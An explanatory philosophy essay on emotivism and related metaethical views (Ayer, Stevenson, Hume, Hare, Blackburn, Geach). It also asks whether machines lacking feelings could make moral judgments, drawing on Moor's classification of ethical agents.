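# Is ethics emotional expression, and can machines have ethics?

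## What does it mean to say that ethics is emotional expression?

Emotivism is the view that moral claims express the speaker's feelings and do not state facts. A person who says "stealing is wrong" is, on this view, doing something close to booing a referee. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer published the best-known statement of emotivism in 1936, and the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson developed it at greater length in the 1940s. Emotivism is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what states of mind lie behind them. It does not settle which acts are right or wrong, so an emotivist can condemn stealing as firmly as anyone else while denying that the condemnation describes anything.

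If moral claims express feelings, a machine that feels nothing seems to have nothing to express, however well it uses moral words. Whether this follows depends on what "ethics is emotion" means and on what it would take for a machine to "have ethics". People use both phrases loosely.

### Stating a fact and voicing a feeling

"Stealing is wrong" and "stealing is common" have the same grammar. The second sentence ascribes a property to stealing, and we could check whether it is true using crime figures. Cognitivists think that the first sentence works the same way, that it states something true or false, and that a person who accepts it has a belief. Non-cognitivists think that the person who accepts it is in a different kind of state, such as approval, desire or the acceptance of a rule. Most of them add that the sentence ascribes no property to stealing, and so cannot be true or false in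 the way that "stealing is common" can. They do not conclude that it is meaningless, so they need another account of what it means, and the varieties of non-cognitivism differ mainly in the account they give.

Emotivists give the simplest answer. In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer argues that someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" works like a "peculiar tone of horror" or extra exclamation marks. On this view, the general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact at all. It is like writing "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks stand, by convention, for moral disapproval.

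Emotivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, the theory that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Both tie the sentence to the speaker's feelings. But "I disapprove of stealing" is a report, true if the speaker does disapprove and false if she does not, which makes subjectivism a form of cognitivism. According to emotivism, a speaker who says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference by noting that we can express dislike of something by saying that we dislike it or by hissing. Ayer used the example of boredom, which a guest can express by saying "I am bored" or by talking about the weather in a flat voice.

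Subjectivism and emotivism differ over what counts as contradicting someone. Suppose Ana says stealing is wrong, and Ben, who has seen her take office stationery for years, replies, "You don't disapprove of it." If subjectivism is correct, Ben has contradicted her, and if he is right about her feelings, what she said is false. If emotivism is correct, he hasn't contradicted her, because she made no statement about her feelings or anything else. He may still have caught her being insincere, since emotivists can hold that moral sentences are conventionally used to perform a speech act that is sincere only if the speaker has the relevant attitude. Someone who cheers for a team without supporting it is similarly insincere without having said anything false, and this kind of insincerity matters a good deal when the speaker is a machine.

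On the emotivist account, moral words express the speaker's feelings and also tend to arouse feeling in the listener, and so to prompt action. Ayer thought that "it is your duty to tell the truth" has a strong element of command, "you ought to tell the truth" has a weaker one, and "it is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion. He also allowed that the same words can be used purely to describe. An anthropologist who writes that stealing is wrong among a certain people may only mean that those people condemn it, which is a statement about a society and can be true or false. Emotivism is an account of moral words used to express the speaker's own attitude.

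Later philosophers still held that moral sentences express states of mind, but they proposed different states. Expressivism is the family of theories that explain the meaning of moral sentences by the non-cognitive states they express, and emotivism is its early form. Allan Gibbard, for example, proposed in 1990 that the state is acceptance of a system of norms, and in 2003 that it is more like having a plan. Neither is much like a sudden feeling of horror. A useful general word for these states is "attitude", meaning a state of being for or against something, which a person may or may not feel as an emotion.

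### Three ways for ethics to "reduce" to emotion

People who say that ethics is just emotion may be making any of three claims. The first, about meaning, is that the sentence "stealing is wrong" serves to express a feeling. The second, about the state of mind, is that to judge that stealing is wrong is to have a certain feeling towards it. The third, about causes, is that feelings are what lead people to judge that stealing is wrong. Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

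Emotions can cause moral judgments. Ana sees a thief snatch an old man's wallet, gets angry, and becomes convinced that stealing is wrong. Her anger caused the conviction, but it does not follow that the conviction consists of anger, or that she expresses anger when she states it. Fear can convince someone lying awake at night that there is a burglar downstairs, yet that conviction is an ordinary belief, which is true or false depending on whether the burglar is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that quick, automatic flashes of feeling cause most moral judgments, and he calls the resulting beliefs "intuitions".

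Suppose Ben has no strong reaction to theft but reads an argument about what would happen to trade if nobody could keep what they bought. He follows it calmly and ends up firmly against stealing. If his judgment simply is this disapproval, then it is an attitude, though it came from reasoning and not emotion. This claim about his state of mind does not yet settle what his words mean. Hermeneutic fictionalists, for example, think that "stealing is wrong" states something strictly speaking untrue, but that people who say it do not normally believe it. On this view, people use the sentence somewhat as they would use a line from a story, to express a non-cognitive state such as an intention to act as if stealing were wrong.

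The claim about meaning can also be held on its own. An official who signs a letter "with my condolences" uses a phrase whose function is to express sorrow, even if she feels none and writes only because she believes a letter is due. "Stealing is wrong" could likewise be a conventional way to voice disapproval, even if the judgment that usually leads people to say it were a belief, reached by reasoning, about the harm theft does. This theory would be odd but not contradictory, and some philosophers have held related views. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons hold that moral sentences do not describe the world but still express beliefs, of a special non-descriptive sort. R. M. Hare, who thought that moral sentences resemble commands, argued at one point that there is no informative way to describe the attitude a person must have to accept a moral sentence.

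Emotivism makes the claim about meaning, and usually the claim about the state of mind as well, but no claim about causes. Ayer explicitly left the question of what produces our moral feelings to psychology and sociology. He complained that Kant and the hedonists had mistaken facts about the causes of moral feeling, such as fear of a god's displeasure, for definitions of moral concepts.

This limits how far psychological experiments can support emotivism. A finding that disgust or anger changes people's moral verdicts bears directly on the claim about causes, but supporting either of the other two claims takes further argument. Two things can always occur together without being the same thing, and Eggers (2022) argues in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that even if emotions turned out to be both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, that would not be a sound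 basis for concluding that moral judgments are made of emotion.

### Emotivism and its rivals

The table compares emotivism with the main alternatives, again using "stealing is wrong" as the example. The first five rows give competing accounts of what the sentence means. Sentimentalism and moral rationalism are instead views about whether moral judgment depends on emotion or on reasoning, so a person can hold one of them along with one of the first five.

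| View | What someone who says "stealing is wrong" is doing | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Stating a fact about stealing that holds whatever anyone thinks of it | Yes |
| Error theory | Trying to state such a fact, when there are none | No |
| Subjectivism | Reporting "I disapprove of stealing" | Yes, if the speaker disapproves |
| Emotivism | Expressing disapproval of stealing, and tending to arouse it in others | Neither true nor false |
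| Prescriptivism | Telling everyone, the speaker included, not to steal | Neither true nor false |
| Sentimentalism | Voicing a judgment to which emotion is essential | Depends on the version |
| Moral rationalism | Voicing a judgment that rests on reasoning and binds any being able to reason | Yes, on most versions |

Error theorists are cognitivists. They think moral claims try to say something true but fail, much as atheists usually think about the claim "God exists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to illustrate the difference between realism and views like subjectivism. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what we think, and we could all be wrong about it. It is also true that the diamond is worth $1,000, but that depends on us. Realists think the wrongness of stealing is more like the diamond's being carbon, while subjectivists think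 it is more like the price.

Some of these distinctions are not sharp. Many emotivists accepted that moral words have some descriptive meaning as well as emotive meaning, and contemporary "hybrid" theorists build on this idea. On one such theory, a speaker who calls lying wrong both ascribes a property to lying and expresses disapproval of that property.

The most important distinction here is between emotivism and sentimentalism. Emotivists are sentimentalists, since they think that a moral judgment is a feeling or attitude, but many sentimentalists are not emotivists. For instance, a sentimentalist could hold that "stealing is wrong" is straightforwardly true because stealing merits resentment, much as "rotten food is disgusting" is true, and that only a being capable of resentment could properly grasp this fact. This view rejects everything distinctive of emotivism, but someone who holds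 it may still think that a machine without feelings cannot make moral judgments. Many people who deny that machines can have ethics are sentimentalists but not emotivists, so refuting emotivism would not answer them.

### What "having ethics" could mean for a machine

Talk of ethical machines is at least as ambiguous. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. His scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

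The least demanding kind is the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor counts even a digital watch as one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. He also cites Qatar's robotic camel jockeys, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Cash machines must hand over the right amount of money, and aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. Nothing in a cash machine represents stealing or the idea that stealing is wrong, though one could say that the machine does not steal from its customers. Its engineers had that idea and designed the machine accordingly. Unethical behavior can be implicit in the same way, as when a virus sets up a computer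 to send spam.

Explicit ethical agents do represent such considerations. They identify the ethically relevant features of a situation, apply general principles to it, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For example, an explicit agent might have to decide whether a starving person's need for bread outweighs the rule against stealing. Moor's examples came from fiction, chiefly the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. He said such agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. He also called sophisticated ones futuristic, but he was writing well before language models could discuss a moral dilemma at length. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, which presents an earlier version of the scheme, Moor (2007) said that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that a single agent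 can be of more than one kind.

Full ethical agents also make ethical judgments and can often justify them, but they have consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity for states that are about something) as well, features we usually attribute to ourselves. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor did not include emotion in this list, but he separately discussed a robot's lack of empathy as an obstacle to its understanding of human needs.

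Watches and cash machines have ethical effects, and emotivists have no reason to deny it. The dispute starts with the explicit agent, which seems to make moral judgments, and is about whether it really does. Moor noted in 2006 that many people draw a bright line between full ethical agents and everything else. Some of them argue that only full ethical agents count as ethical agents, others that no machine could become a full ethical agent, and a person can hold both views.

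The argument from emotion draws a line of its own. Its first premise can come from emotivism: to judge sincerely that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of it, and disapproval is a feeling. It can also come from sentimentalism alone, with no commitment about what moral sentences mean. Either way, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a being that has feelings can make moral judgments.
2. Machines cannot have feelings.
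3. Therefore, machines cannot make moral judgments, and in that sense they cannot have ethics.

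## Why did philosophers come to think that moral claims express emotion?

The idea that only a being with feelings can make moral judgments is much older than the debate about machines. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we tell right from wrong by feeling, not by reasoning. Hume, and Ayer and Stevenson two centuries later, used several arguments that do not all support the same conclusion. Some support only the claim that there are no moral facts. Others support the claim that moral judgments are attitudes, which is a weaker claim than that they are felt emotions.

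### Looking for the wrongness of an act

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), asks the reader to take an act that everyone thinks vicious, such as wilful murder, and to look for the vice in it. The reader will find motives, intentions, passions and thoughts, but no further item that is the vice. It turns up only when the reader looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval. His argument runs roughly as follows:

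1. Reason discovers only relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and matters of fact.
2. The wrongness of an act is not a relation.
3. It is not a matter of fact about the act either.
4. Therefore, we do not discover wrongness by reason. We feel it.

Hume uses the example of an oak to defend the claim about relations. A sapling sprouts from the oak's acorn, grows taller than its parent, and kills it. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, since the victim caused the killer to exist, yet nobody thinks the sapling did wrong. The obvious reply is that the child chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. This seems too quick, because a rationalist can say that wrongness lies in a relation between a choice and the person it harms, and no tree can stand in that relation. Hume anticipates this response and challenges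 his opponents to name a relation that could hold only between a mind's actions and things outside it, which he doubts they can do.

The murder example has a similar gap. Hume assumes that the vice would have to be something in addition to the motives and intentions. A critic could reply that the wrongness of murder just is the deliberate killing of a person who wants to live, so Hume found the vice and failed to recognize it.

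Hume made a better argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751). In geometry, we reason from known relations to unknown ones. But Hume points out that we have to know all the relevant facts before we can condemn anyone, and that condemning them doesn't teach us a new one. Oedipus didn't know that Laius was his father when he killed him. Nero did know that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her, so people who detest him for it have a feeling that he lacked or had suppressed, rather than knowledge that he didn't have.

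Hume was not himself an emotivist, because both of his accounts of moral judgment allow moral claims to be true. In one, he writes that a person who calls an act vicious means only that he has a feeling of blame on contemplating it, which sounds like subjectivism. In the *Enquiry*, he defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and he says that which actions do this is a plain matter of fact. One of the Gifford Lectures describes a progression from Hume's theory, in which a moral judgment reports how people generally feel, to Edvard Westermarck's, in which it reports how the speaker feels, and finally to Ayer's emotivism, in which it expresses the speaker's feeling and reports nothing.

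### Ayer's argument from verification

Ayer was a logical positivist. He thought that a sentence tells us something about the world only if observation could count for or against it. His argument about ethics applies this principle:

1. A sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition, or if observation could count for or against it.
2. Moral sentences are not true or false by definition.
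3. No observation could count for or against them.
4. Therefore, moral sentences state nothing.

Many philosophers would have rejected the claim about observation. Utilitarians who define a right act as the one that produces the most happiness think we can discover which acts are right by observation, and subjectivists think we can do so by studying people's feelings. Ayer found both views attractive because they would have made ethics an ordinary empirical subject. He rejected them because a person can say, without contradicting himself, that some pleasant things are not good or that he sometimes approves of what is bad. If "good" meant "pleasant" or "what I approve of", these remarks would be contradictions. Ayer also rejected the intuitionists' view that we grasp moral truths by a special kind of insight. He argued that people's intuitions conflict, that each side will claim to "know"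 it is right, and that no test can decide between them.

Even if all this is correct, it does not show that moral claims express emotion. Rudolf Carnap, another positivist, applied much the same test and concluded that "Killing is evil" is a command equivalent to "Do not kill", which also states nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early positivists' interest in moral philosophy was partly defensive. Moral language seemed meaningful but unverifiable, which made it a counterexample to their theory of meaning, and they needed to explain it away.

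Philosophers have since largely abandoned the verification principle. One well-known problem is that it seems to fail its own test, since it is not obviously true by definition and no observation could count for or against it. Without the principle, a moral sentence might be unverifiable and still be true.

Some of Ayer's case survives. His point about contradiction goes back to the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that, whatever descriptive property a thing has, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers call this the open question argument. Moore concluded that goodness is a special property unlike any that science studies. Non-cognitivists concluded instead that "good" does not name a property at all. Both conclusions may be hasty. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. An open question shows at most that two expressions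 differ in meaning, and expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. Many non-cognitivists reply that a difference in meaning is what they need, because they think that "good" commends and "pleasant" only describes. But the difference could have another explanation, perhaps that "good" has a correct definition too complicated for competent speakers to recognize.

Non-cognitivism also appeals to people who think that only natural things exist and can't see how wrongness could be one of them. It lets them condemn theft without believing that theft has an extra property of wrongness. But error theorists hold the same view of the world and conclude that moral claims are false, so we can't infer from that view alone whether people who call stealing wrong are trying to state a fact.

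Simon Blackburn, a contemporary expressivist, has an argument that does not depend on verification either. Suppose someone says that two thefts were alike in every respect except that one was wrong. We would think she did not understand the word "wrong". Blackburn's explanation is that the purpose of moral judgment is to guide our choices among things according to their natural features, and treating identical cases differently would defeat that purpose. Cognitivists who identify wrongness with some natural property can also explain this easily, since two acts with all the same natural properties would then have the same moral ones. Blackburn replies that this doesn't explain why merely understanding the word is enough to see that the two thefts can't differ only in wrongness. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether the open question argument works.

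### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Moore had also raised an objection to subjectivism, and Ayer admitted that it applied to his own theory. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, and each is only reporting his feelings, both may be right and they have nothing to dispute. They don't contradict each other if they are expressing their feelings, as Ayer held, either. Ayer replied that people never really dispute about values. They argue about an agent's motives or an act's effects, hoping that someone with a similar upbringing will react as they do once he sees the facts. If he doesn't, they give up arguing and say that his moral sense is undeveloped. Ayer challenged anyone who doubted this to invent an argument about value that was not really about logic or fact.

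Stevenson's less drastic answer was that people do disagree about values, but that not all disagreement is a conflict of beliefs. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he gives the example of two people deciding how to spend an evening, one of whom wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. They disagree in an ordinary sense, though neither has to believe anything that the other denies. He called this "disagreement in interest" and later "disagreement in attitude".

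The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a fuller example of his, in which a union demands higher wages and a company refuses. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Price records and company accounts could settle these questions. They also disagree in attitude, because the union favors the raise, the company opposes it, and each wants to change the other's attitude. If the accounts show that the company can afford the raise and it comes to favor the raise, the dispute ends, even if the two sides never agree about the cost of living. But if the company accepts all the union's figures and still opposes the raise, the dispute continues. Stevenson concluded that the disagreement in attitude is what makes the dispute a moral one.

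We can turn this into an argument for non-cognitivism:

1. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is right.
2. If moral judgments were simply beliefs, people who agreed on all the facts would have nothing left to disagree about.
3. Therefore, moral judgments are not simply beliefs.

A moral realist will ask what "all the facts" includes. If it includes moral facts, the union and the company don't agree on all of them, since only one side thinks refusing the raise is unfair. If it leaves moral facts out, the two sides may still have opposing beliefs about them. So the argument works only for someone who already doubts that there are moral facts beyond the prices and profits. I think Stevenson's distinction is better as a defense. It shows how two people can disagree about thrift even if neither is stating a fact, so it answers Moore without relying on Ayer's claim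 that disputes about value never happen.

Stevenson held that two people disagree only if at least one of them wants to change the other's mind. But two strangers on different continents can disagree about capital punishment without knowing that the other exists. Philosophers usually repair this detail of the account by distinguishing being in disagreement, which requires only attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, from having a disagreement, which is something people do together.

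### Emotive meaning

Stevenson thought that earlier theories were wrong to treat moral judgments as descriptions of what people approve of. He likened the difference between those theories and his own to the difference between "describing a desert and irrigating it". A munitions maker who declares that war is good is trying to change people's attitudes. If he were only announcing that he approves of war, he would have no need to get excited, because people would readily believe him. Nor is he saying that most people approve, since he might insist all the more strongly if he found that few did.

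Moral words are suited to this because of their emotive meaning. Stevenson defined a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, built up through the history of its use, to produce or result from people's feelings. He distinguished this tendency from the speaker's purpose on a particular occasion. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but a man who calls her an old maid without meaning any contempt will still offend her, because contempt has become attached to the phrase. Similarly, it would be hard to express delight by saying "alas". So a moral word can have its usual emotive meaning even when the speaker feels nothing, though an emotivist may still say that such a speaker has made no sincere judgment.

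Stevenson's rough model for "This is wrong" was "I disapprove of this; do so as well." In 1937 he had used a version with "like" and warned that people cannot start liking something just because someone tells them to, so a moral word has to influence them more subtly than a command does. A mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" is closer to what he had in mind. She is trying to shape their preferences rather than describe them, and if they believe her, the sentence may become true. Another problem is that the model's first half reports the speaker's disapproval, which brings back subjectivism. According to Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism*, Stevenson withdrew this pattern of analysis in 1963.

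He also noticed that people can exploit emotive meaning by redefining words. *Persuasive Definitions* (Stevenson, 1938) begins with the word "culture". Suppose a community calls people cultured if they are widely read and know the arts, and the word has become a term of praise. A critic who cares more for imagination then says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity. He has changed what the word describes but kept the praise, so anyone who accepts his definition will tend to admire different people. Stevenson suspected that some philosophical definitions work the same way. He thought that if we define "good" as what most people would approve of when fully informed, we have "dressed up democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". Someone who says that a machine could, or could not, be ethical "in the true sense" may be redefining "ethical" in this way.

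### Do moral judgments move us by themselves?

Stevenson required any account of "good" to explain its "magnetism", by which he meant that a person who recognizes something as good must acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favor. Hume had built an argument on a similar thought. It owes nothing to verification, and it is probably still the most important argument for non-cognitivism. In its modern form it runs:

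1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong thereby has at least some motivation not to do it.
2. A belief cannot motivate anyone without the help of a separate desire.
3. Therefore, moral judgments are not beliefs.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. Suppose two customers notice that a shop's till is unattended. One reaches for the money and the other calls the assistant. They share a belief but act differently because they want different things. Hume thought that reason affects conduct only by telling us that something we care about exists or by showing us how to get it. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that it keeps him healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume thought every such chain of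 reasons has to end in something a person wants for its own sake.

Hume's argument that reason is inert is less convincing than these examples. He says that reason discovers truth and falsehood, that passions and actions are neither true nor false, and that reason therefore cannot produce or prevent them. But a belief can help cause a passion or an action even if the passion or action is neither true nor false. Kant and later rationalists reject the Humean theory itself and hold that reasoning can move us without a prior desire.

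The other premise is motivational internalism, the claim that motivation comes with the moral judgment itself. Externalists deny this. They think most people who judge stealing wrong avoid it because they also want to do what is right, just as people who believe a mushroom is poisonous avoid it because they also want to live. Hume's evidence is compatible with externalism. He observes that duty "often" governs people, which is what we would expect if moral judgments were ordinary beliefs and the desire to do right were common. His conclusion requires internalism, which is a stronger claim than this observation supports.

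If both premises are true, a moral judgment is at least partly something like a desire, an intention or a plan. That leaves open whether a person must feel it. Hume identified moral judgment with a feeling, but he conceded that the feeling is often "so soft and gentle" that we mistake it for a thought. Stevenson identified attitudes by their causes and effects. For example, a chess expert might open weakly against a novice because he believes the move is strong or because he wants to be kind. We can tell which by considering what he would do if his beliefs or wants were different, without asking what he feels. Anyone who uses the motivation argument to show that only feeling beings can make moral judgments must therefore also show that whatever does the motivating has to be felt.

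### The person who judges but does not care

Ben, the man with a habit of taking office stationery, might say, "Yes, it's stealing, and stealing is wrong. I just don't care." If he means it and feels no reluctance at all, philosophers call him an amoralist. Externalists accept that he really does judge stealing to be wrong. On the simple emotivist theory, he cannot sincerely call stealing wrong without being against it. So if amoralists are possible, moral judgment does not guarantee motivation, and the simple theory is false. Psychologists have asked whether psychopaths are real amoralists, but the objection requires only that amoralists could exist.

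Hare replied that such a person uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense. Ben means that stealing is what other people call "wrong", and he makes no moral judgment of his own. This is plausible for a bored schoolboy who says that swearing is wrong, since he may only be repeating what his teachers think. It is much less plausible for an amoralist with independent opinions. Suppose Ben argues carefully that eating meat is wrong, although his whole society disagrees, and then orders steak without a qualm. He can't just be reporting what others call wrong, because they don't call it that. Hare's defender has to say that Ben is still alluding to someone's standards, or that he has some faint, unnoticed reluctance. The defender then starts to look as if he would protect internalism from any evidence.

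Another reply is that Ben's sentence could conventionally express disapproval he doesn't feel, just as a person can apologize without feeling sorry. This explains how he can use the word properly, but not how he can silently think that eating meat is wrong. Also, if "wrong" conventionally expresses disapproval, "stealing is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as incoherent as "it's raining, but I don't believe it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Woods and notes that many such sentences don't sound incoherent.

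Many internalists have therefore weakened their claim. Some say that moral judgment motivates people insofar as they are rational, which allows for an amoralist who is irrational or deeply depressed. Others say that it motivates normal members of a community. Hare's example of a missionary among cannibals supports this looser kind of connection. The missionary finds that the cannibals use a word to commend people and guide their choices, though they apply it to people he would never praise, such as successful collectors of scalps. He should still translate it as "good". The example concerns how a community generally uses the word, so it leaves room for individuals who use it without caring.

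The weaker versions of internalism don't give non-cognitivists the support they wanted. If a person can judge an act wrong and have no motivation, because he is irrational or unusual, then the judgment could be a belief. And if the judgment is an attitude, it is hard to see how even an irrational person could make it without having the attitude. So the amoralist most directly threatens the version of internalism that best supports emotivism. Emotivists can still insist on that version, but then they have to explain away every apparent amoralist, and I don't think Hare's reply covers enough of them.

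### Reasons and propaganda

Critics also objected that emotivists cannot tell a moral reason from propaganda. If the point of moral talk is to change attitudes, anything that changes them seems as good a reason as anything else. The objection affected Stevenson's career. Yale denied him tenure, apparently because he had concluded in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

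Stevenson thought that facts can support a moral judgment without proving it, just as "We'll catch cold" supports "Close the door" by pointing to a consequence that the hearer wants to avoid. He thought that facts usually do more to settle a moral dispute than the emotive force of the words. But suppose that a sympathetic man and a cold one agree about all the consequences of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good. The sympathetic man has no rational method left for changing the other's mind, but he may still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to share his sympathy. Stevenson called this persuasion and saw no reason to scorn it.

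So an emotivist can distinguish influence that works by changing beliefs from influence that works directly on feeling. That isn't quite the distinction the critics wanted, because a propagandist can manipulate people with only true statements by choosing which ones to tell them. Emotivists can also reply more generally that "manipulative" is itself a word of condemnation. They can explain how the munitions maker's talk works without endorsing it, and Stevenson said he would gladly join in condemning it on another occasion.

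This answers the charge that emotivists must approve of propaganda. Critics will still say that a good reason supports a conclusion whether or not anyone favors being moved by it, and an emotivist can't say that in the sense they intend. Hare agreed with the emotivists that moral judgments are not descriptions, but he thought they had given up too much of the rationality of moral argument. He tried to show that such judgments must obey logical rules. The problem of moral inference is whether attitudes can obey such rules, and it is harder for emotivists than the complaint about propaganda.

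### Which feeling is moral disapproval?

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre accused emotivists of arguing in a circle. They say that moral judgments express approval or disapproval, but people also disapprove of haircuts and undercooked rice, so emotivists need to say which kind of disapproval they mean. If they answer "moral disapproval", they seem able to explain it only as the kind that moral judgments express. Ayer is open to this charge because his exclamation marks stand for a feeling of "moral disapproval" that he leaves to psychologists to describe, and they could hardly begin without some way to tell which feelings to study.

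Hume said that a feeling about someone's character is moral only when we consider the character in general, without regard to our own interests. We may hate an enemy for his courage because it is dangerous to us, but still esteem it when we set that danger aside. Stevenson said that a person who merely likes something is disappointed when it fails, while someone who morally approves of it is indignant or shocked. Neither philosopher uses the word "moral" to identify the feeling, so neither account is openly circular.

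But this account may still be circular, because the emotion may itself depend on a moral judgment. What distinguishes indignation from annoyance seems to be the thought that someone has done wrong. If a person must already judge an act wrong in order to be indignant about it, indignation cannot explain what that judgment is. The same problem arises for Gibbard, who explains wrongness partly in terms of when guilt and resentment are rational. To avoid it, an emotivist has to identify these emotions without mentioning wrongness, for example by what typically causes them and what they lead people to do. Resentment tends to follow an injury and to make people protest or retaliate, and guilt makes them confess and repair the damage. I think this is the most promising answer to MacIntyre, but it identifies moral attitudes by their causes and effects, and an emotivist who relies on it still has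 to show that a state with those causes and effects must also be felt.

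## If moral claims express emotion, how can we reason with them?

According to emotivists, people who call an act wrong are voicing a feeling and trying to spread it, and this use explains what moral words mean. But people also use moral words without condemning anything, as when they ask whether stealing is wrong, deny that it is, or work out what would follow if it were. The British philosopher Peter Geach based the most famous objection to non-cognitivism on this fact.

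### Tormenting the cat

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagines a father reasoning about his children. Applied to a single act, the reasoning runs:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Geach's own second premise covers every kind of act, but the difficulty is the same. Emotivists explain the first premise by saying that the father is condemning the tormenting of the cat. But he doesn't condemn it in the second premise, which even a boy who thinks tormenting cats is harmless fun could accept. The boy would only be agreeing that if it is bad, getting his brother to do it is bad too.

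So the words "tormenting the cat is bad" express no disapproval when they come after "if". If their meaning is the disapproval they express, they mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then depend on a change of meaning, like this one: "Ana is at the bank. If Ana is at the bank, her feet are wet. So her feet are wet." The first "bank" is a business that lends money, and the second is the side of a river. The father's argument obviously doesn't work that way. Geach insists that "bad" must mean exactly the same thing each time it occurs.

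Geach credited the principle to the German logician Gottlob Frege. A thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it, so "it is raining" means the same on its own as in "if it is raining, the match is off". Philosophers therefore call the objection the Frege-Geach problem. Geach accepted that a father who asserts that tormenting the cat is bad thereby condemns it. But he denied that this is what "bad" means, since the word keeps its meaning where nobody is condemning anything.

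Validity is also a problem. Logicians usually call an argument valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, so emotivists who think moral sentences are neither true nor false need another definition. Ayer had said that all genuine argument in ethics is about logic or fact, but his theory makes it hard to see how logic applies to moral sentences, since an exclamation like "Tormenting the cat!!" doesn't entail anything.

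### Hare's logic of prescriptions

R. M. Hare compared moral claims to imperatives rather than exclamations. Like exclamations, imperatives are neither true nor false, but they do seem to have a logic. The order "Feed every animal in the house" and the fact that the cat is an animal in the house together imply "Feed the cat". Someone who accepts the order and the fact but rejects the conclusion has made a logical mistake.

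On Hare's theory, moral claims are universal prescriptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who calls an act wrong is committed to judging every relevantly similar act wrong, no matter who does it or when. If a boy condemns his brother for tormenting the cat and later torments it himself, he violates his own prescription. This requirement of consistency constrains moral argument in a way that Ayer's theory did not.

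It still doesn't account for the father's argument. If it is bad for me to torment the cat, universality implies that it is bad for my brother to torment it. But getting him to do it is a different act, and only the second premise connects the two. That premise puts a moral claim after "if", where an imperative cannot go. "If don't torment the cat, then..." is not grammatical English. Geach complained that Hare had no model of imperative logic that looked likely to handle such a premise.

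Hare replied in 1970 to a similar objection by John Searle. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, credits this reply with shaping nearly every later attempt at a solution. Hare pointed out that "this is green" and "this is not green" are true in different circumstances, yet nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. We can work out when the longer sentence is true from the meaning of "not" and when the shorter sentence is true. Non-cognitivists can similarly say that "this is bad" is suited to condemning things, and that we can work out what a longer sentence is suited to do from the meaning of words like "not" and "if" and what the shorter sentence is suited to do. "Bad" then makes the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, including those that condemn nothing.

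This answers the charge that "bad" is ambiguous, but Hare still needed to say what a sentence with "if" is suited to do, and to show that the answer makes arguments like the father's valid. A definite rule is not enough because, as Schroeder points out, a rule that turned every sentence containing "not" into a promise to get married before July would be definite but useless as an account of what "not" means. Hare never worked out the rules himself.

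### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

In 1984, Simon Blackburn proposed that a moral sentence with "if" expresses an attitude towards a combination of other attitudes. On his account, the father's second premise expresses disapproval of a state of mind in which someone disapproves of tormenting the cat but not of getting their little brother to do it.

Suppose the father accepts both premises but doesn't mind when his elder son gets the younger one to torment the cat. He is then in a state of mind that he himself disapproves of. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility". The father can repair it by disapproving of what his elder son did, or by giving up one of the premises. The proposal also explains how the boy who enjoys tormenting cats can accept the second premise, because the boy would be disapproving of a combination of attitudes that he doesn't have.

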